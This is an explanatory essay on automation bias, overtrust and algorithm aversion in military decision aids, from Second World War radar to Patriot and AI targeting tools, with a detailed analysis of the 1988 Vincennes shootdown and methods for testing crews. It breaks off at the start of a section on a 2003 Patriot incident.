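# Automation bias and overtrust in military decision aids: how armed forces have dealt with them since the Second World War

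## What automation bias is, and what has been automated on the battlefield since 1940

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists studying airline cockpits brought the term into use in the 1990s, but armed forces had by then faced the problem for half a century. Since about 1940 they have used machines to detect aircraft, calculate where a shell will meet its target, distinguish friend from enemy and recommend what to shoot at. The machines do most of these jobs faster than people can, and usually more accurately, so crews have good reason to rely on them. The danger arises in the rare cases when the machine is wrong and the crew could discover the error but doesn't.

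### The terms

A decision aid is a system that gives a person information, a classification or a recommendation to use in making a decision. An air-defence system, for example, keeps a record, called a track, of the position, movement and assigned identity of each object its radar detects. When the software labels a track "hostile" on the operator's screen, it is acting as a decision aid. An AI-enabled decision aid does the same kind of job using a model trained on data instead of rules written by engineers. One example is software that marks tanks in drone footage after training on thousands of labelled pictures of tanks.

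Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a machine. For example, an operator might fire on a track labelled hostile even though the flight plan shows a friendly aircraft due to return on that course at that time. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when software filters out a low-flying cruise missile as clutter and the operator, hearing no alarm, overlooks the faint returns still visible on the screen.

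Overtrust is trusting a system more than its reliability in the situation warrants. The same confidence can be right in one place and wrong in another. A crew that has learned to rely on its identification software over empty desert overtrusts it by relying on it just as much in a crowded air corridor. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting machine advice that is right. A patrol leader who takes a road because it was clear last week, even though the route-planning software has correctly marked it as mined, shows algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, argue that aversion can do as much harm as automation bias, and that a person free of automation bias need not be averse to machines.

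Alberdi (2009) warns that a term like "over-reliance" can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Someone who sees that an operator followed a bad recommendation may conclude that the operator relied too much on the machine and order more training, but training does not address every cause of that behaviour.

The remaining two terms, in-the-loop and on-the-loop control, concern who must act for a weapon to fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on the author's more than 35 years as a psychologist working with US Army air-defence systems, defines in-the-loop control as a mode in which people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. In on-the-loop control, the system runs automatically while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. For an engagement, meaning the firing of a weapon at a particular target, the practical test is what happens if the person does nothing.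 With a person in the loop, the missile stays in its launcher until an officer approves the shot. With a person on the loop, the system acts unless someone stops it, as when a ship's gun fires on an incoming missile unless a sailor holds it back.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) uses a finer scale of five levels. From most to least human control, people deliberate about a specific target before any attack, choose from a list that a program suggests, approve a target that the program has selected, have a limited time to veto it, or play no part. Bode and Watts class even the approval of a machine-selected target as on the loop, since the person only reacts to the program's choice. This departs from the simple test, but they reasonably argue that when a system works at machine speed, a required approval shrinks in practice to a brief chance to object. An officer with a few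 seconds to approve a target can hardly look for other evidence, so a place in the loop does not by itself protect against automation bias.

### The laboratory demonstration

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka describes the participants' tasks in *Automation*, the final report to NASA on the research. Eighty undergraduates sat, one at a time, before a screen divided into four. In one quarter they used a joystick to keep a moving circle aligned with the symbol for their own aircraft, a continuous task that took most of their attention. Another quarter showed a map, and they had to press a button each time their aircraft passed a waypoint. A third quarter showed gauges with red zones, and when a gauge went into the red they had ten seconds to press the matching button.

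The last quarter was for an automated monitoring aid, which only half the participants had. It announced each event and recommended a response. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could miss events or give faulty advice, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Afterwards, everyone in the group remembered that the instruments were accurate.

Each participant faced 100 events over eight trials, each lasting a little more than eight minutes. The aid handled 88 of the events correctly. In six others it gave no prompt, although the gauges or the map showed that action was needed, and in the remaining six it made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted.

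The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41 per cent), while the unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent). Pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing an event. On the six events with wrong advice, the aided students followed it an average of 3.92 times (65 per cent). Only one of them never followed it, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times. There is no comparable figure for the unaided students because they received no advice.

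Students with the aid nevertheless scored higher overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, against 83.68 for students without it. The difference works out to about eleven more correct responses on the 88 routine events and about six fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. That is a good trade for students pressing buttons, but the total score is the wrong measure if one of the twelve events is a friendly aircraft with two people in it.

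More surprisingly, the students followed the aid even though they underrated its accuracy. They thought it was right about 81 or 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports a similar gap between belief and action among pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all of them then shut down an engine on a false fire message alone, and afterwards stated on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Commanders will therefore learn rather little by asking crews how far they trust their equipment.

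The causes of this behaviour are less settled than its existence. According to Aviation Today, Skitka and her colleagues pointed to people's tendencies to minimise mental effort, to slacken when they share a task, to spread responsibility, and to defer to authority, treating the computer as the authority. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Skitka's NASA report also raises the more basic question of whether people who follow bad advice never look at the other instruments, or look and discount what they see. The answer matters for designing a remedy, because putting the gauge next to the recommendation might help people who never look but would do little for those who discount what they see.

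The participants were students earning course credit, with ten minutes of full practice and nothing at stake, so the 65 per cent figure is not an estimate for a missile crew. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that behavioural research on automation bias in military settings remains scarce. Even so, the experiment shows that the effect exists, that it can be large, and that warning people the machine is fallible does not eliminate it.

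### Why a better aid can make its errors harder to catch

Making the machine more accurate may not reduce automation bias. The same 2026 paper cites a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Part of the reason is that checking takes attention and, with a reliable aid, rarely finds a fault. If an aid is right 94 times in 100, a person who checks every output finds an error about once in 17 checks. If it is right 999 times in 1,000, they find one about once in 1,000 checks, and each check takes just as much attention. Most people will stop checking, and every uneventful watch makes them more confident that they can. They also lose practice at recognizing faults because they hardly ever see one.

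A second mechanism affects even operators who check the machine's output. Suppose an operator who must call a track friend or enemy gets 2 in 100 wrong when working alone (a rate invented for illustration), and that operator and machine err independently. If the machine is wrong 6 times in 100, it is at fault in about three out of four disagreements, so the operator should keep to their own judgement. If the machine's error rate falls to 1 in 1,000, it is at fault in only about one disagreement in twenty. An operator who always gives way will then be right in about nineteen disagreements out of twenty, but will let through every error the machine makes.

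So deferring to the machine can be a sensible policy on average, but it still removes the human check entirely. Better accuracy is still worth having, because an aid that errs once in a thousand cases does less damage with nobody checking it than one that errs sixty times in a thousand with a half-attentive operator. But that comparison depends on errors occurring at random, and in war they tend to cluster in situations the designers did not foresee, some of which an enemy has deliberately created. A crew's experience of a machine in routine use is then a poor guide to how reliable it will be when they most need to know.

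### What the machines took over, and what people kept

The first generation of battlefield automation was a response to faster aircraft. *Radar*, an American report on the science of the Second World War, explains that aircraft of the 1930s had become too fast for a listening watch to give adequate warning, and that measuring their range optically was always hard and sometimes impossible. Radar took over detection and ranging, but people still did almost all the interpretation. Bode and Watts describe how, during the Battle of Britain, staff at headquarters filtered and plotted the reports from radar stations before passing them to the fighter squadrons. Identification friend or foe (IFF), radio equipment that sends a signal to an aircraft and recognises a friendly coded reply, came into use in the same years and gave the plotters another piece of evidence.

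Gun predictors automated the arithmetic of aiming. A shell needs several seconds to reach an aircraft, so the gun must point at where the aircraft will be. The US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight made that correction automatically while the gunner still followed the target by hand. The M9 director, an electrical analogue computer from Bell Labs, aimed the guns from radar data, leaving people to pick the target and order fire. The Computer History Museum's *M9 Gun Director demonstration at Bell Labs* highlights its success against the V-1, the German flying bomb. The V-1 was close to an ideal target because it held a constant course, speed and height, as the predictor's calculations assumed, and radar operators could easily identify it by the way it flew. Later systems have rarely had targets so easy to predict and identify.

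The next step was to connect many radars to one computer. MIT Lincoln Laboratory traces its founding and that of the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) to September 1949, when an American aircraft collected air samples containing debris from the first Soviet atomic test. The United States feared a mass bomber raid, and the narrator of a US Air Force film warns that fast bombers could arrive "before we could determine their tracks" (reproduced in Computer History Museum, 2017). SAGE automated the transmission of radar data, the tracking of aircraft and much of the calculation for guiding interceptors. According to MITRE, an engineering organisation that grew out of the project, it eventually had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centers and 3 combat centers. Operators still identified aircraft. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* shows the console where they pointed a light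 gun at an aircraft on the screen to assign it an identification number. By the time SAGE became fully operational in 1963, missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat.

In the early 1960s the United States built long-range radars in Alaska, Greenland and England to warn of missile attack, and about a decade later it added satellites that detect the heat of a launch. The Soviet Union built its own warning network. Computers in these systems took over detecting missiles, calculating their trajectories and predicting where the warheads would land. Duty officers had minutes to judge whether a warning was real, and political leaders still decided how to respond. Safeguard, an American missile-defence system that operated briefly in the 1970s, automated much of the response too. Hawley recounts that its computer ran most of the battle once someone gave the order to begin. He thinks this was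 reasonable for a system meant to meet the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit.

Navies also faced the speed problem. *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, a history of the US Naval Tactical Data System by Boslaugh, a retired captain, begins with the kamikaze attacks and the postwar fleet air-defence exercises. From the early 1960s the system replaced plotting by hand, shared tracks between ships by radio and helped match weapons to targets. Officers assigned identities and gave the orders, and the book's title reflects the distrust some of them felt at first. Aegis, which entered service in 1983, combined a radar that detects and tracks automatically with computers that rank threats and control the ship's missiles. The crew normally decides what each track is and the captain authorises the shot, but the system can also fire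 under rules the captain has set beforehand.

Navies automated more of their defence against missiles in the last few kilometres before impact. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet anti-ship missiles that flew low over the water. The US Navy's response included Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can search for targets, track them and fire without further orders. The crew decides when to switch it on and can stop it. Bode and Watts report that by 2017 the manufacturer had produced more than 850 of them for over twenty states.

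Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, reached its first units in January 1984. Its computers took over tracking, classification and the calculation of each engagement. It can fire when an operator approves or, in automatic mode, unless an operator intervenes. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard. That logic did not suit Patriot, which works at lower altitudes, where airliners, friendly jets and enemy aircraft share the sky. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they are reliable in the situations they were designed for and unreliable in unusual ones. Operators had to handle the ambiguous cases, provided they had the time and expertise.

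Bode and Watts argue that operators of air-defence systems have gradually moved from active control to passive supervision, which has left them with a role both minimal and impossibly complex. Bode and Watts support a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and their catalogue of 28 systems relies on open sources, but their description fits air defence well. Operators who once plotted raids themselves now watch a machine do it, and must take over when it meets a situation it can't handle. People have kept more of the work elsewhere on the battlefield.

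Artillery gunners used to find the elevation and direction for each shot from printed tables and graphical instruments. The US Army introduced a digital field computer to do this around 1960, and later systems also passed requests for fire between observers and guns and proposed which unit should shoot. Computers now calculate the ballistics, including corrections for wind and temperature, while people still locate the target, decide whether to fire on it and check that no friendly troops are nearby. The weak point is therefore now the data people enter rather than the calculation, because a computer given the wrong grid reference will still produce an exact solution for it.

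From the 1990s onward, armies fitted vehicles and headquarters with networked terminals that gather position reports and sightings into one shared map, a job previously done by an officer with a radio and a grease pencil. Commanders still decide what to do, but they must also judge how old a report is, who made it, and whether two symbols are the same enemy vehicle seen twice, none of which is clear from the symbols. An empty stretch of map can lead to an omission error, since it may mean either that no enemy is there or that nobody has reported one. Some of these systems now generate recommendations as well as pooling sensor data, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin list Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva among them.

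The newest generation consists of models that find or rank targets, including the American Maven Smart System and Israel's Gospel and Lavender. They take over work that earlier machines did not do, such as looking through imagery for a vehicle or searching large databases for people who may be combatants. People formally keep the decision to strike, but what they have to check has changed. A trained model applies patterns from its data that often nobody can state, whereas a gun predictor applied laws of motion that an engineer could write down. At present, the same authors observe, the model's errors often take the form of plausible but false outputs, unlike a dead screen or an absurd reading.

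## Telling overtrust from distrust, confusion and faulty design

A fatal mistake by a crew with good equipment can have several explanations. The crew may have believed the machine when it was wrong, or disbelieved it when it was right. They may have attached a correct reading to the wrong aircraft. Or the designers may have built a system that few people could operate properly in combat.

Choosing the wrong explanation for an accident can make matters worse. Training crews to doubt the machine is a sensible response to overtrust, but if the crew had disregarded correct data, the training will encourage more accidents of the same kind. A better display does little for an officer who never looks at it and relies on what colleagues tell him, and reprimanding someone does not fix faulty software.

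It can be hard to tell whether an error came from overtrust, distrust, confusion or faulty design. After the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, investigators had the ship's computer recordings of the airliner's flight from take-off to impact, but people who have studied them still disagree about the cause.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which contains a report by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his superiors' comments. Fogarty's team had the data tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system. Analysts at a naval laboratory in Virginia used them to reconstruct the airliner's path second by second and most of the buttons the operators had pressed. They could not recover what the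 captain and his two senior assistants, who made the decisions, had called up on their own consoles.

The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats, some of which had shot at her helicopter. She and a frigate had opened fire on them at 06:43 GMT. One of the cruiser's guns jammed, and she turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell from the consoles. Her captain, Will Rogers, had received warnings of increased hostile activity over the Independence Day weekend. He also knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and the air force.

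At 06:47 an Airbus took off from there for Dubai, 27 minutes late, with 290 people on board. Standing orders for American ships in the Gulf put every aircraft coming from Iran in the category "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner was under suspicion before anyone on the *Vincennes* had assessed it. Over the next seven minutes the crew's account departed from the tapes twice, first over the aircraft's identity and then over its altitude. (Times are GMT, and distances are in nautical miles from the ship.)

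| Time | Aegis tapes | Crew's reports and actions |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet; IFF code used by civil and military aircraft | Identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots; same IFF code | Supervisor announces a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Ship tells its headquarters that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turns away; one officer tells Rogers it may be an airliner |
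| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Radio warnings to the aircraft give its altitude as 9,000 and then 10,000 feet; Rogers holds fire at 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | From about 15 miles, an operator reports falling altitude |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet, 383 knots; missiles hit | Ship later reports the target at 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |

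The false identification probably began with a genuine signal. IFF equipment queries aircraft in several modes. Civil and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, but the Airbus had no equipment for Mode II, and American intelligence had linked the Mode II code 1100 to Iranian F-14s. The sailor supervising identification could query aircraft himself with a separate indicator, which accepted replies only from a band of distances that he set by hand. According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, he selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the band still covered the airport. When code 1100 appeared, he took it for the airliner's reply.

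Any of several military aircraft on the ground there could have sent it, since atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far. Aegis also kept its own IFF record, which automatically matched each reply to a track, and for this track it contained only the Mode III code 6760. A second operator, the tactical information coordinator, testified that he questioned the aircraft again after the announcement and received only Mode III. But the whole team had now heard "F-14", and another sailor typed the label on to the large screens the senior officers used.

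The reported descent is harder to explain. The altitudes that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the same coordinator began calling out a falling altitude at every break in the talk on the internal voice circuit, eventually shouting. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first of these calls, Rogers decided to fire. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have read out the distance, which was falling, instead of the altitude. Because the testimony differed so much from the tapes, Fogarty called in Navy medical officers, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Three other operators supported the coordinator, though Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached their view independently.

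Some of the testimony was mistaken. One sailor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away. It was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, as it fell into the sea. Investigators with only interviews to rely on might well have concluded that the aircraft had dived at the ship.

### Too much trust in Aegis, or too little?

Overtrust in Aegis could explain the shootdown only if the system gave the crew wrong information and they accepted it. The tapes contain no such information, and show that Aegis had the altitude, speed and IFF code right throughout. Crowe pointed out that its makers had never claimed it could identify a type of aircraft, and that they left that judgement to people. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired on the airliner if he had relied only on the computer's information.

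The overtrust reading is still partly right. The identification supervisor trusted an instrument that was, in effect, pointing at the wrong place. An officer who sees "F-14" on a screen full of radar data may also trust a colleague's guess as much as the radar data. The testimony doesn't settle whether anyone on the *Vincennes* did so, but the risk exists on any display that mixes sensor measurements with entries typed by a person.

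In their 2024 study, Kahn and colleagues reach nearly the opposite diagnosis. They contrast the Army, whose Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 after trusting their system too readily, with the Navy, which taught its crews to prefer human judgement. They argue that a bias against automation did harm aboard the *Vincennes*, because Aegis worked correctly and the crew did not take in what it showed.

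The second half of that claim is sound, but the evidence for a bias against Aegis is weak. Kahn and colleagues write that the system identified the aircraft as civilian, but by Crowe's account it could not have. It showed a climbing aircraft with an IFF code that a fighter could also have sent. One of their main pieces of evidence for the Navy's scepticism is a training manual from 1991, three years after the event. More importantly, the crew freely used Aegis data in their radio warnings to a suspected enemy, which they would hardly have done if they distrusted the system. In the recordings they told the aircraft that it was at 7,000 feet, then 9,000, then 10,000, and each figure matched the tapes.

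Algorithm aversion does not fit well either, because a person must notice advice before rejecting it. The U.S. Department of Defense record suggests that the officer advising Rogers on air threats never looked at the console directly in front of him. General George Crist, the commander responsible for American forces in the region, criticised him for telling the captain that the aircraft was diving without checking it. The officer explained that he had worked with the men making the reports, knew them to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them". This was overtrust in colleagues. As in automation bias, he accepted a confident report instead of checking the evidence, but teaching him that computers are fallible would not have corrected the problem.

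So confusion over the IFF indicator best explains the first error, and people's unchecked trust in one another best explains why it spread. The coordinator's false altitude remains unexplained, though one proposed explanation traces it to the design of Aegis.

### Faults built in before the ship sailed

Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that investigators of military accidents don't look back far enough. Two older theories dominate the subject. One holds that accidents are inevitable in complex, fast-moving systems, and the other that a well-run organisation can prevent them. Ding argues that both concentrate on what happens once equipment is in service, when contractors and procurement officials have already made most of the choices that determine its safety.

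Ding mainly criticizes the "waterfall" method of developing software, in which officials write down the requirements and engineers then design, build and test the product in sequence. The people who will operate it have little say until the tests at the end, when changes are slow and expensive. He blames this for displays that are hard to use, weaknesses that nobody discovers because the engineers don't know how crews will use the system, and known faults that are too expensive to fix.

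The second kind contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers in 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit their barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer had run for so long without a restart that its timing had become inaccurate. Specialists knew of the problem and had written a correction, but had given it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for that long.

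His best witness on the *Vincennes* is Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis. Jaffe had used earlier naval systems in the Vietnam War. He recalls pushing in the mid-1970s for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and ending up screaming at his boss about it. Without one, an operator in battle had to remember an aircraft's earlier altitude and compare it with the current one. Jaffe also recalls that the Navy discussed the written requirements with the engineers in a single meeting that lasted a few hours.

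Jaffe told this story after the accident had proved him right, which is a reason for caution. But Crowe recommended much the same thing within seven weeks of the shootdown, asking the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, which could not then display live altitude. Crist also somewhat underestimated the difficulty when he criticised the air-warfare adviser, believing that one glance at the console would have revealed the climb. Without such an indicator, one glance would have shown only a height, such as "12,000 feet", and the officer would have needed a second look some seconds later to learn whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. That first reading would still have contradicted anyone who claimed that the aircraft was already low.

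Ding also reports naval officer Kristen Dotterway's theory of why the airliner was wrongly thought to be descending. The *Vincennes* had first given the airliner the track number 4474. The frigate USS *Sides* had numbered it 4131, and Aegis automatically adopted that number. By the time someone on the *Vincennes* asked about 4474, the computer had reassigned it to an American aircraft descending to land on a carrier far away.

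The Navy's timeline supports part of Dotterway's theory. At 06:51 a British warship transmitted the track number 4474 for a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds, and the system returned an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 knots the crew later reported for an airliner that was doing about 380. The altitude fits less well, because 11,900 feet was not low and a five-second look would hardly establish a descent. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of track numbers, but his reasoning concerned two aircraft sharing the number 4131, so it does not rule out confusion over the reuse of 4474. The theory may explain the wrong speed, but it is still conjecture as an explanation for the reported descent.

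If she is even partly right, Ding's practical point is persuasive: a system that changes a track's number should alert the people using it. His general theory about the waterfall method of developing software has weaker support. By his own account, the armed forces typically used that method, so it produced both systems that worked and systems that failed. Three accidents and one contrasting success, the planning software of the 2021 Kabul airlift, cannot show how much the method raises the risk. But they do show that an inquiry limited to what happened aboard the ship will miss causes that the Navy could remove.

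### Judging a crew when the ending is known

Readers of the timeline know that the aircraft was an airliner, so they notice the climb, the civil code and the one officer who suggested a commercial flight. Rogers had to weigh those against signs of an attack that look weaker in hindsight. The aircraft came from an airfield that Iran had used to launch fighters during a battle in April, and it flew straight towards the ship. It was late, three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, and did not answer the ship's calls. The pilot was probably busy with air traffic control, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, but nobody on the *Vincennes* could have known this.

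Past experience was ambiguous too. According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before the shootdown. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, so a crew who had just challenged an aircraft had reason to expect a military one. But more than a thousand commercial flights a week crossed the area, and the ships had seldom needed to challenge them. An aircraft picked at random was therefore very likely to be civil.

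The senior officers had the tapes but still disagreed about which errors mattered. Crowe thought that neither the F-14 label nor the false descent had decided the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft closing on the ship would have looked threatening anyway. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* records Crowe telling reporters that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight. This put the burden of proof on the airliner, and no instrument on the ship could have proved with certainty that it was not hostile.

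Operators nevertheless took the blame before the inquiry was public. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that overwrought sailors had misread good radar data, which relieved officers who had feared for the reputation of Aegis. Crist issued an administrative censure over the affair, but Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci ordered it withdrawn on Crowe's advice, according to the U.S. Department of Defense report and its covering memorandum. Ding counted more than 70 references to Rogers in the official report and none to RCA. He suspects that boards of military operators avoid looking into procurement because they do not want to implicate senior officials.

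It is also possible to be too sympathetic to the *Vincennes* crew, because recollections from the *Sides*, 18 miles away, suggest that a competent crew could reach a different judgement from much the same data. One man on the *Sides* read the aircraft's Mode III code and judged it to be a regular airline flight. An officer there watched it pass 11,000 feet and turned his attention elsewhere, partly because he doubted that it posed a threat even if it was an F-14. However, these recollections date from after the event, and the *Sides* was neither fighting gunboats nor in the aircraft's path. A fair test of the *Vincennes* crew would put many other crews through the same seven minutes, without telling them the outcome, and count how many fired.

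### Measuring how far a crew relies on the machine

To measure how often a crew trusts a machine wrongly, someone has to compare a long series of its recommendations with the truth, and count separately how often the crew followed wrong advice and how often it rejected right advice. A single accident cannot show these rates.

A hypothetical aid makes 200 recommendations, 190 right and 10 wrong. Each decision has only two options, so rejecting wrong advice leads to the right action and rejecting right advice leads to the wrong one. Three crews use the aid as follows.

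| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 190 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Agreement with the aid | 100% | 94% | 85% |
| Correct outcomes | 95% | 96% | 90% |

Crew A accepts every recommendation, so its 95 per cent is the accuracy of the aid. Crew B follows three wrong recommendations and rejects five right ones, and its eight errors give it a score one percentage point higher than A's. Crew C rejects every wrong recommendation but also rejects twenty right ones. A commander who saw only the bottom row would prefer A to C and would not learn that A provides no check on the aid.

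The overall agreement rate is even less informative. A perfect crew would agree with this aid 95 per cent of the time, accepting the 190 right recommendations and rejecting the 10 wrong ones. But a crew that followed all 10 wrong recommendations and rejected 10 right ones would also agree 95 per cent of the time, despite making 20 errors. Because right recommendations far outnumber wrong ones, the agreement rate mostly reflects how the crew treats good advice. The top row shows overtrust, at 100, 30 and 0 per cent, and the second row shows aversion, at 0, 2.6 and 10.5 per cent.

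Which crew is best depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Crew C does the least damage, despite its poor score, if following a wrong recommendation is more than five times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Crew B does the least if the two errors are equally harmful. The ratio is hard to set in air defence, because a wrong recommendation may be to fire on an airliner or to ignore a missile. Testers should therefore also count false "hostile" and false "friendly" advice separately.

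Comparison with an unaided crew shows how much the machine contributed to an error. If a similar crew working without the aid would have misjudged two of the same ten difficult cases, then only about one of crew B's three errors is due to the advice, and the other two reflect how hard the cases are. Skitka's experiment had an unaided group for this reason. Console recordings can also show whether an operator called up the contrary evidence before accepting the advice. The missing recordings from the senior officers' consoles on the *Vincennes* would have shown whether those officers did.

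### Why testers must plant the faults

Ordinary service produces too few errors to measure. If an aid is wrong once in a thousand recommendations, a crew must handle about 30,000 recommendations to meet 30 errors. Many of those errors will also go unrecorded. When a crew accepts a false "hostile" label and destroys the aircraft, the log shows a hostile aircraft destroyed, and the error comes to light only if somebody notices that the victims are missing. Iran Air noticed that its flight was overdue, but when the victims are in a truck or on foot, reports that they are missing may never reach the people who keep the log.

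Testers therefore have to plant faults in exercises, where they know the truth, and the crew must not be able to predict them. A crew that can guess when a planted fault is due will catch it, and the test will overstate how well they detect faults. According to Ding, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, found before the shootdown that crews in Aegis trials could work out the likely direction, timing and type of the test threats.

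Planting too many faults also spoils the test. People catch more errors when a machine's accuracy visibly varies, as Lyell and Coiera's review found, so a crew that meets a fault every ten minutes becomes warier than it would be in service. It is better to spread a few faults over many watches and crews. The tests should also include correct advice that looks implausible, because otherwise a crew could get full marks by rejecting everything odd.

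Small samples limit what anyone can conclude. Suppose that a crew meets 30 planted faults and follows none of them. If its true rate of following such faults were 10 per cent, the probability of catching all 30 would be 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent, which is unlikely but possible. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the probability would be 21 per cent.

Statisticians usually express this as an upper limit, the highest true rate at which a crew would still follow none of the faults at least 5 per cent of the time. For 30 faults it is 9.5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of faults gives a quick approximation, here 10 per cent. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, a crew would have to face about 300 planted faults without following one. Crew C, which followed none of its ten, could still have a true rate of about 26 per cent.

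The calculation also assumes that the faults are independent and typical of those that will occur in war. Thirty versions of the same fault provide much less evidence than thirty independent faults, because an operator who spots the first will probably spot the rest. A crew that has learned to spot an IFF reply from the wrong aircraft may still accept a track whose number has changed.

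## Deciding what the system may do without a human decision

An armed force can limit overtrust by deciding in advance which actions a system may take without a person's approval. American commanders set four different rules for Patriot in under twenty years. In 1984 they told crews not to let the system fire by itself, but after the 1991 Gulf War they allowed it. In March 2003, after a Patriot missile killed two British airmen, they kept the automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. In April, after another Patriot missile killed an American pilot, they forbade crews to fire without the Air Force's permission.

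### Two modes in one machine

An engagement begins the same way in both of Patriot's modes. The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's own transmissions). The operators add information the computer lacks, such as reports from other units. They judge whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement (the orders that define when a unit may fire) allow a shot.

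According to Hawley, the modes differ only at launch. In semi-automatic mode the operator is "in the loop" and must order the launch, while in automatic mode the operator is "on the loop" and the system launches unless the operator intervenes. In both modes, an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

In automatic mode, the crew can therefore veto the computer's choices, but Hawley complains that they can do little else. He calls the mode mostly "all-or-none", with few points at which operators can influence those choices while leaving the rest of the work to the computer.

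Patriot took this mode from Safeguard, where it had been reasonable because the sky was nearly empty, but Patriot had to operate in busier airspace. According to Hawley, the Army included the mode because it was available and because some Cold War emergencies might call for it.

Some officers wanted Patriot's automatic mode to be the normal way of fighting. Hawley worked on Army studies of the question from the late 1970s, and their results supported the view that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The first units to receive the system therefore had guidance not to use the mode.

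### How the 1991 war reversed the guidance

Starting in 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles as well as aircraft, which left operators less time to decide. Hawley, a critic of the automatic mode, accepts that these engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to approve each step. When Iraq fired Scud missiles in 1991, operators switched Patriot to automatic mode and engaged them.

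That exception was reasonable, since the rule was written with aircraft in mind. The problem was the Army's general conclusion that crews could rely on the automatic mode. How many Scuds Patriot actually stopped is disputed. Hawley declines to judge, but he cites critics such as Theodore Postol, who told a House committee in 1992 that optical evidence indicated high miss rates. Even a perfect record against Scuds would not have justified the Army's confidence, because hits on real missiles do not measure how often the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile. Reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during the war were better evidence on that question, though they were only anecdotal.

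In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against the new course and made his case to the developers of the system and its training, but he says he did not persuade them. The Army went on to shorten training and to put less experienced people in the crews. Hawley's account deserves some caution because he is recalling his own correct prediction, but there were other warnings. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, describes a series of operational tests in which the software misclassified tracks. The results were not incorporated into crew training or operating procedures.

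### The Tornado

Patriot units entered the 2003 invasion of Iraq with permission to fire only at tactical (short-range) ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, at anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, notes that they had no air-defence role.

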